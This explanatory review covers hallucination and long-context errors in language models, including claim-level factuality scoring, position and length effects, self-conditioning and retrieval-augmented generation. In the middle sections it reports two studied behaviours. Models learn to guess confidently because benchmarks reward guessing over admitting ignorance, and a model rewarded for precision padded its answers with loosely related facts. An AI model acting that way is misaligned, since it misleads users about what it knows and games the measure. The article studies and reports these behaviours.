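# Retrieval and Episodic Memory as Remedies for Long-Context Errors and Hallucination in Language Models

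## Hallucination, context windows and external memory

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do agents, which are programs that work through a task in many steps. The models write fluently whether or not they have the facts, and they sometimes invent statements, which researchers call hallucinations. They also make long-context errors, which are mistakes on a long input that they do not make when given only the relevant part.

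Developers have tried to reduce both kinds of error by giving models a memory outside the network. One approach searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question. The other keeps a record of what the model has read, written and done, and retrieves parts of it later.

### How a model writes

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software picks one and adds it to the text. Then the same computation runs again on a text that is one token longer. If x is the user's input and y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ are the tokens written so far, the model computes

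p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

the probability of the next token given everything before it.

The model's weights and its context window determine that probability. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed during use. They hold the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. Nobody can look up a fact in the weights like an entry in an index, and revising one is hard. The context window is the text, measured in tokens, that the model can take into account at one time. Instructions, documents, earlier conversation and the unfinished answer all share this space. Text that has dropped out of the window has no effect on the next token.

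The window also contains the model's own words, which the formula treats as input just like the user's. If the model invents a date in its second paragraph, it writes the third with that date in its input. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found that some of the wrong citations in first answers reappeared in later ones in *HALLUHARD*, a test built on three-turn conversations.

### False of the world, or unsupported by the documents

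A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact although neither real-world evidence nor the documents supplied to the model support it. This definition involves two tests, which can give different results. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a travel brochure about Scottish bridges, and the model writes that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890. The date is correct, but if the brochure does not include it, the statement is unsupported by the document. If the brochure misprints the date as 1980 and the model copies it, the summary matches the brochure but is factually wrong.

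Early research on summarisation tested for hallucination by checking summaries against the source document. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if the input article did not support every part of it. This definition includes true additions, such as the year "2016", which a model added to a summary about the London mayoral election although the article never mentioned it. But over 90% of the hallucinations that added material from outside the article were wrong.

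Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found a very different proportion. They checked 2,838 names, dates and other entities in summaries by a later model. Of these, 441 were absent from the source but true, and 421 were absent from the source and either false or impossible to confirm. Maynez and colleagues counted whole stretches of text rather than single entities, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the later result fits their earlier observation that models with more general pretraining were more often right when they went beyond the article.

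Some researchers would instead compare a statement with the model's training data. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on data up to September 2023 that says the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By the end of 2024 this was false, but it agreed with the training data, so Bang and colleagues class it as a failure of factuality rather than a hallucination. The distinction is sensible because outdated knowledge can be corrected with new information, while a model that would otherwise invent an answer may need to decline to give one. It is hard to apply, however, because outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues used Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most developers train on it.

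Most studies check a model's output against either facts about the world or a source document, but not both. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which the researchers used.

### Two memories outside the weights

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means finding passages in an outside collection and putting them in the prompt before the model writes. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words, and a search component picked the few that best matched each question. The language model then computed each token's probability from the question, a retrieved passage z and the tokens already written, so the formula above gains one term: p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁). The computation still uses the model's weights. When no retrieved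 passage contained the answer to a question from one standard set, the system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time, presumably by combining hints in the passages with parametric knowledge.

Episodic memory, a term from psychology, is memory of particular past events, with their time and setting, as opposed to general knowledge. *Position* (Pink, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues for building such memory into agents and lists five properties. The memory lasts, the model can reason about its contents explicitly, a single exposure is enough to form it, it concerns one specific occasion, and it keeps the circumstances, such as when and why the event happened. In their scheme, software moves material from the context window to an outside store and later brings back the relevant episode. They also propose a slower process that trains the stored episodes into the weights. If an agent tried a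 software library on Monday and broke the program, it could find both the failure and the reason for it on Thursday, even though Monday's work was no longer in the window. The text fragments in an ordinary RAG collection usually lack details of when and why something happened.

In principle, RAG can correct errors that occur because a fact is too rare or too recent for the model's weights to hold. It can also help with a long document, because the model reads only the relevant passages. RAG alone cannot stop the model from adding a claim that the passages do not contain, and if the collection has a misprint, the answer may repeat it.

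Episodic memory addresses errors caused by forgetting. A model that contradicts an earlier chapter, repeats a failed step, or drops an earlier instruction could avoid the error if it retrieved the right episode in time. Episodic memory does not help with facts the model has never encountered. It also stores mistakes along with correct information, so a model can later retrieve its own hallucination and treat it as evidence.

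### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

Researchers need to count hallucinations to test whether either remedy works, but a long answer is usually partly right and partly wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40% of the sentences in biographies by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information, so they divided the text into smaller units that they called atomic facts. An atomic claim, the more neutral term, is one checkable statement from a longer answer. For example, "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" contains two atomic claims.

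The method splits an answer into atomic claims and checks each one against a chosen source. An answer's precision is the fraction of its claims that the source supports, and the score is the average precision over all the prompts the model answered. Min and colleagues assumed that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that every claim counts equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies as the text to check and Wikipedia as the source because these assumptions roughly hold there.

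Human annotators checked biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which had a search engine, 71.5%. These systems date from early 2023, so their scores are now only of historical interest, but the method stayed relevant for longer. Because human checking cost about $4 per biography, Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a language model checks each claim against retrieved Wikipedia passages and labels it true or false. The best variants came within two percentage points of the human score for a whole system, but were less reliable on individual claims.

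If 3 of the 20 atomic claims in an answer are unsupported, the answer's precision is 17/20, or 85%. The table compares this answer with two others that a model might give to the same question.

| Answer | Claims | Unsupported | Share unsupported | Supported claims ÷ target of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 20 | 3 | 15% | 0.85 |
| Cut to the 5 safest claims | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0.25 |
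| Original plus 20 easy truths | 40 | 3 | 7.5% | 1.85 |

The short answer gets a perfect score but leaves out 12 true facts. The padded answer halves the share of unsupported claims without correcting any errors. Min and colleagues recognized this weakness and advised reporting the score with the number of claims and the share of prompts declined. In their automatic comparison, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had about the same precision, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37.

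Training can shorten a model's answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model answer each practice question ten times, then trained it on the most precise answer to each. Over six test sets, precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. When they instead used reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts earn a numerical reward, and rewarded precision alone, supported claims rose to 30.0 per answer. But a second model, acting as judge, preferred these answers to the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons, and some of the added facts had little to do with the question. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model answered that he was an immigration attorney, then recited correct facts about immigration law.

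The natural correction is to measure recall as well, the share of the facts an answer should include that it does include. Wei and colleagues tried this in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE). They divided the number of supported claims by a target number, as in the last column of the table. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer point out in *Beyond Precision* (2026) that this target was the median number of claims that a group of models produced, so it depended on how many claims the tested models tended to make and not on what the question required. Chen and colleagues object that a similar measure in VeriScore, a later scoring program, can exceed 1, as it does in the padded row. Jafari and colleagues instead extract a list of facts from documents retrieved for the question and count how many of them the answer covers.

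SAFE's other change was to check claims against the web. A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, it writes a Google query, reads the results, and uses them to write another query. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim. According to *MAD-Fact* (2025), SAFE agreed with paid human annotators on 72% of claims and was correct in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. This is a good result for SAFE, and it also suggests that hurried human labels are not a reliable standard of truth.

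SAFE reads only the snippets that a search engine shows, which are enough to check encyclopedia facts but often not a detail on page 30 of a paper. Fan and colleagues compared its judgments of whether a source supported a claim with those of two postgraduates who had read the sources. SAFE agreed with the postgraduates 81.8% of the time, and a program that fetched full texts agreed with them 87.9% of the time. The postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The comparison covers only about 120 claims from ten answers, so the ranking is tentative. In one case, SAFE rejected a correct claim about a physics review because the snippets did not include the relevant passage.

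A factuality score can depend more on how much evidence the checker sees than on which model wrote the answer. Jafari and colleagues used the same 183 biography prompts as Min and colleagues, and GPT-4o-mini scored 13.3%, despite being newer than the ChatGPT of 2023. The low score probably reflects thinner evidence rather than a sharp decline in models' ability to write biographies. The retrieved documents yielded an average of only 11.4 reference facts per person, and any true claim outside them counted as unsupported.

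### When an answer cites its sources

Citations give the checker a specific document to open, but they also introduce another kind of error. A reference failure occurs when a cited source does not exist or the answer describes it wrongly. For example, an answer would contain a reference failure if it cited "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials" as a source, because Fan and colleagues made up that physics title for a test. An answer that named a real court case with the wrong year would also contain one.

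A content-grounding failure occurs when the cited source does not support what the answer says. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA, a published set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the reference is accurate, but SimpleQA was designed to have questions whose answers would not change over time. A reader who only confirms that the paper exists will miss the error, and so will a program that reads only the abstract. The presence of a citation is not a good sign of support either. In the Perplexity biographies of 2023, Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

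Fan and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if either the reference check or the content check fails. Under their rules, content automatically fails when its reference does, because no verified source supports it. The two failure rates therefore overlap and cannot be added together. Retrieval should help most with references, since the model can copy the title and address of a document it has just found. Supporting the claim is harder, because the right passage has to reach the context window and the model has to stick to it. In their tests, content-grounding failures remained common even with web search.

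## How errors arise in long inputs and long outputs

A passage can be in the context window and still have little effect on the answer. A model may also begin a task correctly and go wrong after fifty steps, or invent a fact because it never learned the true one. These errors have different causes, and neither retrieval nor episodic memory addresses all of them.

### Where the evidence sits

The best-known cause is the position of the evidence in the input. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were distractors that a search program had ranked as close to the question although they did not answer it. The researchers then varied the position of the useful passage. Across 2,655 questions, accuracy was usually highest when that passage came first or last,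 and much lower when it was in the middle.

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the passage containing the answer, and 56.1% when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the one containing the answer in the worst position, its accuracy fell below the 56.1% it scored with none.

A larger context window did not help GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose versions with windows of about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens scored almost the same on inputs that fitted both. Liu and colleagues also tried a task without natural language, in which the model had to find a random identifier in a list of up to 300 pairs and return its partner. Claude 1.3 did this almost perfectly, but several other models failed most often when the pair was in the middle of the list. Putting the query both before and after the list made performance nearly perfect. Doing the same with questions about documents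 barely changed the pattern of errors, so the difficulty there went beyond matching strings.

Later tests on longer inputs showed a different pattern. One experiment in *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-context tests, placed the evidence at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the evidence was near the end. On long inputs, they often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start, so "lost in the middle" no longer described the problem well.

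*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) hypothesizes that models miss information in the middle of long inputs because long training examples rarely teach them that any position can hold something crucial. To test this, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on questions whose answers depended on segments of about 128 tokens inside texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The retrained model largely overcame the problem. This is encouraging because developers can change training data more easily than the network's basic design.

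### Length hurts even when the model finds the evidence

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (October 2025) tested whether a model that has found the evidence answers as well on a long input as on a short one. It should do so if position effects come only from failing to find the evidence. "Retrieval" in their title means finding text inside the prompt, not searching an outside collection.

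One study took short problems that models usually solve and split each into evidence and a question. The evidence came first, then filler, then the question. This resembles a long chat in which the user asks about something from the beginning. Keeping the evidence in one block at the start also made it easy to find. The four tasks were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, short programs, and adding up three variables from a list of 50.

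Du and colleagues tested separately whether a model could find the evidence in a long input and whether it could solve the problem. In one run the model had to recite the evidence and the question, and any deviation counted as failure. In another it had to solve the problem, with no instruction to recite anything. When essays by the programmer Paul Graham padded the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited the evidence and question exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, about as well as it did on the short versions. But its accuracy in solving the problems fell by 24.2%, even though the input was far below the model's advertised limit of 128,000 tokens.

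Much of the decline in scores came as inputs first grew longer. On the variable sums, Llama scored 96% without filler and lost 59 percentage points by about 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell by only 8 points. Mistral-7B started at 68% and lost 44 points, while its recitation score fell by 2.

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. Both models generally did better than with essays, but at 30,000 spaces each still lost at least 7 points on every task, and Llama lost 48 on the variable sums. In one failure, the prompt gave x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces and a request for x3. The model wrote that x2 equals 100, then three steps later wrote that it did not have the value of x2.

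Blank space still takes part in the computation, so the final version masked the filler. A language model computes each token by weighing the earlier ones, a process called attention, and masking excludes chosen tokens from this process. The model then processed only the evidence and the question, as in the short version, but with a large gap in position between them. At 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score fell by 50 points from 57.3% on the programming task and by 21.1 points on the multiple-choice questions. The smallest drop for either model on any task was 7.9 points.

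The distance between the evidence and the question could itself be the cause, so Du and colleagues ran another test with the blank space before the evidence, which put the evidence and the question together at the end. Accuracy still fell, by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. But the spaces were visible to the model again in this test, whereas masking had hidden them and kept the distance. No single test removed both the filler and the distance, so "length alone" in the title is a little stronger than the experiments support. They do establish that a model can reproduce the evidence perfectly and still fail to use it.

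Larger commercial models lost less accuracy, though Du and colleagues tested them only with blank space and did not measure their recitation. GPT-4o kept a perfect score on the variable sums and lost between 7 and 8.5 points on school mathematics. Gemini 2.0 improved on the mathematics by at least 6 points at every length. The paper prints identical figures for Claude on two tasks, so those results are best left aside.

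Du and colleagues propose shortening the input. The model first recites the relevant evidence, then solves the problem in a new prompt that contains only the recited text and the question. On school mathematics with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o was tested on two question-answering tasks from RULER, an established long-context benchmark. Its largest gain was on the harder task at 32,000 tokens, where accuracy rose from 68.4% to 72.4%.

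Shortening explains only part of this gain. Mistral improved by 5.6 points even on problems with no filler, and GPT-4o by about 2 points at 4,000 tokens, so restating the evidence probably helps by itself. The method also depends on accurate recitation. Du and colleagues left the smaller models out of the RULER comparison because those models recited the wrong material and scored below the baseline.

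All the models in these experiments are now old, and the performance losses of a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 are a poor guide to those of today's strongest models. The reasoning for shortening the input holds up better. Retrieval can also shorten the input, which is a reason to use it even when the whole text would fit. However, adding retrieved documents to a prompt that already contains enough information makes the input longer.

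### Why small errors add up

Long outputs introduce a problem of arithmetic. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and success at one step does not affect the others. The chance of getting all of them right is then

p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without error. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance is about 90%.

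Long answers work the same way if each atomic claim counts as a step. A model whose claims are each 98% likely to be true has an 82% chance of writing ten claims without a false one, but only a 45% chance of writing forty. Its precision is the same in both cases, but a reader who needs the whole answer to be right is much worse off with the long one.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. If s is the success rate that a user requires, the longest task the model can handle is about

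H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. The table applies both formulas, taking a 50% success rate for the last column.

| Accuracy per step | All 10 right | All 100 right | All 1,000 right | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,932 |

Each row has a tenth of the errors of the row above and allows tasks about ten times as long. People have drawn opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (autoregressive models write one token after another). Sinha and colleagues point out that the same formula makes small gains in accuracy very valuable. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks small on a test of short questions, but it increases the length of task a model can handle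 from 69 steps to 693.

### Why the steps are not independent

The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout a task and that the model never corrects a mistake. Both assumptions are wrong for real models. After making one error, a model may become more likely to make another, which is called self-conditioning. It may also correct the error, so that one bad step doesn't ruin the task.

To measure self-conditioning, Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which each step is trivial. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model needs no outside knowledge, because the dictionary is in the prompt, and no plan, because the user supplies the words in order.

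Sinha and colleagues first ran the task on open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. A model that stayed 99% accurate on each turn would take 69 turns to reach that point, so accuracy per turn must have dropped during the run.

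Accuracy could have dropped because the conversation was getting longer, or because the model's own mistakes were accumulating in it. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even if that total was already wrong, so an earlier mistake did not by itself make later turns incorrect.

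Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more errors, an effect called self-conditioning. Greater size largely removed the length effect over 100 turns, but not self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they still got worse as the share of errors rose.

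This probably happens because training teaches models to continue a text in the way it has begun. That is useful when the prompt contains good examples, but it can also lead a model to add more wrong sums to a transcript already full of them. Something similar may explain why Fan and colleagues saw false citations return in later turns of a conversation.

Self-conditioning makes a model more likely to make another error once it has made one. If errors were independent, a mistake at step 20 would leave step 21 as reliable as before. In a long report, self-conditioning therefore makes false statements more likely to cluster. It does not lower the chance of an error-free run, because it has no effect until the first error.

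Thinking models, which are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer, did not have this weakness. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh, and its written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

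For models without thinking, removing earlier turns from the prompt also reduced self-conditioning, but telling the models to check their own answers did not fully solve it. Episodic memory could also reduce self-conditioning because it keeps most of an agent's past outside the context window, unless it retrieves the old errors.

Thinking also lets a model do more steps in one response. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of words whose values models could sum at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. With thinking, the limit was 120 steps for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude-4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If the compounding formula held exactly, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

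That conversion is rough, because a model can add the numbers in any order or recheck part of the sum. The task is also much simpler than ordinary work, where an agent has many possible actions and several acceptable plans. Sinha and colleagues describe success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. But they also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including one about online shopping.

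Self-correction is harder to put into a formula, and their main measure does not account for it. How much self-correction helps depends on the task. An agent that writes a faulty program can run it, read the error message and try again, so a lower step accuracy may be good enough. A false date in a biography produces no error message, so the model will detect it only if something prompts a check, as a retrieved document could.

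### Why models guess

None of this explains why a model invents a fact in the first sentence of a short answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as such a judge. One sets a threshold and labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above the threshold. If the model cannot tell true statements from plausible false ones, it must be giving some false ones a substantial probability, and it will sometimes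 write them. In simplified form, the result is

error rate when writing ≳ 2 × error rate when judging.

The full version subtracts two corrections. The first is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, which is only 1/364 for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps it small. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text, which pretraining rewards.

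Birthdays are a hard case because they follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling rules from examples, but knowing a thousand birthdays does not help it predict another. Under the theory, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The argument uses an old statistical idea, that the share of things seen only once is a good estimate of the share not yet seen. The argument holds even if every sentence in the training data is true.

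Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors, but it still guesses. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to benchmarks, most of which give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of getting a date right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. If developers train and select models to do well on these tests, they will get models that guess.

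Kalai and colleagues would write a penalty into the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, and the guess that was worth 0.1 points is now worth −8.

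The mathematics of the scoring rule is sound, but how much of today's hallucination comes from the rule is less certain, because Kalai and colleagues did not train otherwise identical models under the two rules and compare them. The incentive is still real, and changing it would take little effort.

Retrieval can remove much of the hallucination that starts in pretraining. A model cannot work out a person's birthday, but it can easily copy the date from a retrieved passage. Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, so a model that has learned to guess may still do so when the search finds nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues state that their result about scoring applies equally to models with RAG.

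Search also helps little when the model already has all the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, even though the word was in the question. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, correctly answered 1 by spelling out the word and checking each letter.

### Which errors have shrunk by late 2026

The strongest models now rarely fail to find a passage in a long input. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page reports results on MRCR, a test in which the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one of several near-identical requests in a long conversation. With eight such requests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to one million. The models in *Lost in the Middle* struggled with inputs a hundredth of that size.

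Combining information from across a long input remains harder. The GraphWalks benchmark tests this with a prompt that lists the connections in a large network. One version requires a breadth-first search, following the connections outwards from a starting point, level by level. Agentpedia, a website that summarises the results in Anthropic's documentation, reports F1 scores for Claude Mythos 5 and the earlier Opus 4.8. F1 combines precision and recall, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

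| Test | Input length in tokens | Earlier model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MRCR, eight requests | 256,000–512,000 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 91.5 | GPT-6 Astra: 100.0 |
| MRCR, eight requests | 512,000–1 million | GPT-5.6 Sol: 73.8 | GPT-6 Astra: 96.3 |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search | 256,000 | Opus 4.8: 85.9 | Mythos 5: 91.1 |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search | 1 million | Opus 4.8: 68.1 | Mythos 5: 79.4 |

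Mythos 5 lost almost 12 points on the search task between 256,000 and one million tokens. On a simpler GraphWalks task, which only requires finding the points that link directly to a given one, it scored 97.5 at one million. Much of the difference is probably because the search takes several steps, each depending on the last. Longer inputs also contain larger networks, so GraphWalks cannot separate errors compounding across steps from the effect of length alone, which Du and colleagues looked for. Both companies have since released newer versions, so these scores may understate what the best models can do.

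Self-conditioning should also be less of a problem now, at least on simple tasks, because the leading models generate reasoning before they answer. GPT-5 executed 2,176 steps in 2025, and its successors can probably do more.

Recent models still often guess when they do not know an answer. OpenAI reports that its internal hallucination benchmark fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, but this seems to concern false claims about the model's own capabilities, which the launch page says fell by a similar factor. For facts about the world, a better source is *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator that measures how often models guess on factual questions they cannot answer. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest top model, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra also gave more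 correct answers than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. Knowing more facts or having a good search engine would give a model fewer occasions to guess, but neither makes it more likely to admit ignorance on the remaining questions.

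## Retrieving documents once, before the model writes

Retrieval can spare a model from guessing only if the search finds a useful passage. In the simplest kind of RAG, software searches the collection once, using the user's question as the query. The model then writes the whole answer with the results in its prompt.

### From documents to a prompt

*A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) divides the usual pipeline into four stages: chunking, embedding, ranking and generation. Chunking means cutting documents into passages short enough that several fit in a prompt. Lewis and colleagues used Wikipedia passages that did not overlap.

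An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a text. A neural network is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Embeddings usually contain between a few hundred and about 4,000 numbers. The passages stay the same from one question to the next, so developers embed them once and store the embeddings in an index.

When a question arrives, the software embeds it too and looks for the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

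cos(q, z) = (q · z) / (|q| × |z|).

The dot product q · z multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and |q| and |z| are the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Suppose a user asks when the Forth Bridge opened, and the question's embedding is (4, 3), which has length 5. The collection holds three passages, each with an invented vector of only two numbers.

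| Passage | Vector | Length | Dot product with question | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Forth Road Bridge opened in September 1964. | (12, 5) | 13 | 63 | 63/65 = 0.97 |
| The Prince of Wales opened the Forth Bridge in March 1890. | (3, 4) | 5 | 24 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| Oats grow well in cool, wet summers. | (−3, 4) | 5 | 0 | 0/25 = 0 |

The top result is a distractor because it is about the Forth Road Bridge, a later bridge near the railway bridge that the user means. Such mistakes are common because the embedding of a passage has to serve every possible question. Many systems therefore add a reranker, a model that reads the question and one candidate passage together and scores how well they match. Running it on millions of passages would take too long, so it checks only the best candidates from the first search. Here it should move the 1890 passage to the top, which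 it could not do if the first search had missed that passage.

Finally, the software puts the k highest-ranked passages in the prompt, along with the question and an instruction, and the language model writes the answer. With k = 1 and no reranker, the prompt would contain only the passage about the wrong bridge. With k = 2, it would contain both dates, and the model would have to choose between them.

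Lewis and colleagues ranked passages by the dot product alone, which gives the same order as cosine similarity if all the vectors have length 1, as most now do. Other systems use BM25, an older formula that scores a passage by how many of the question's words it contains, giving rare words more weight.

### How the first RAG model combined passages

Most systems now put all k passages in one prompt. The model of Lewis and colleagues instead read each passage separately and combined the resulting probabilities. For a question x and an answer y,

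p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the top k passages z. The search component supplies p(z | x), which is larger for passages with a higher dot product. The language model supplies p(y | x, z), the probability of the answer given the question and that one passage. The result is a weighted average over the passages.

Lewis and colleagues built two versions, which take this average at different points. RAG-Sequence computes the probability of the entire answer from each passage and averages once at the end:

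p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · Π p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

RAG-Token averages over the passages at every token, then multiplies the averages together:

p(y | x) ≈ Π Σ p(z | x) · p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

In both formulas, Π multiplies over the tokens of the answer and Σ adds over the passages.

The difference matters when an answer needs two passages. Suppose the answer should name two Hemingway novels, *A Farewell to Arms* and then *The Sun Also Rises*, and treat each title as one token. The search finds one passage about each novel and gives both a weight of 0.5. At either position in the answer, the model gives the title in the passage it is reading a probability of 0.9, and the other title 0.1. RAG-Sequence then gives the correct answer a probability of

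0.5 × (0.9 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09,

while RAG-Token gives it

(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25.

For an answer that names *A Farewell to Arms* twice, RAG-Sequence gives a probability of 0.41 and RAG-Token again gives 0.25. RAG-Sequence therefore favours answers that fit a single passage, while RAG-Token can draw on several. If the passages described two people with the same name, RAG-Token might wrongly combine one person's birthplace with the other's career.

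Lewis and colleagues saw RAG-Token switch between passages as it wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway. The passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* had the most weight when the model wrote "Sun", and another passage had the most weight when it began *A Farewell to Arms*. The weights evened out after the first word of each title, apparently because the model could finish the title from knowledge stored in its parameters.

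Training needed only questions with their correct answers, not labels showing which passages the search should return. It adjusted the language model and the network that embeds questions but kept the passage embeddings fixed, since changing them would have meant rebuilding the index repeatedly. Human judges compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, one by RAG-Token and one by BART, the same language model without retrieval. They found the RAG-Token clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the BART clue more factual in 7.1%.

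### Whether retrieval reduces invention

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, tested similar systems on conversations about Wikipedia topics that did not appear in training. Researchers from their own laboratory judged 100 responses from each system. The table includes FiD-RAG, which encodes the passages separately but lets the model use all of them at once while writing.

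| System | Passages retrieved | Responses with some false content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BART, no retrieval | 0 | 68.2% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% |

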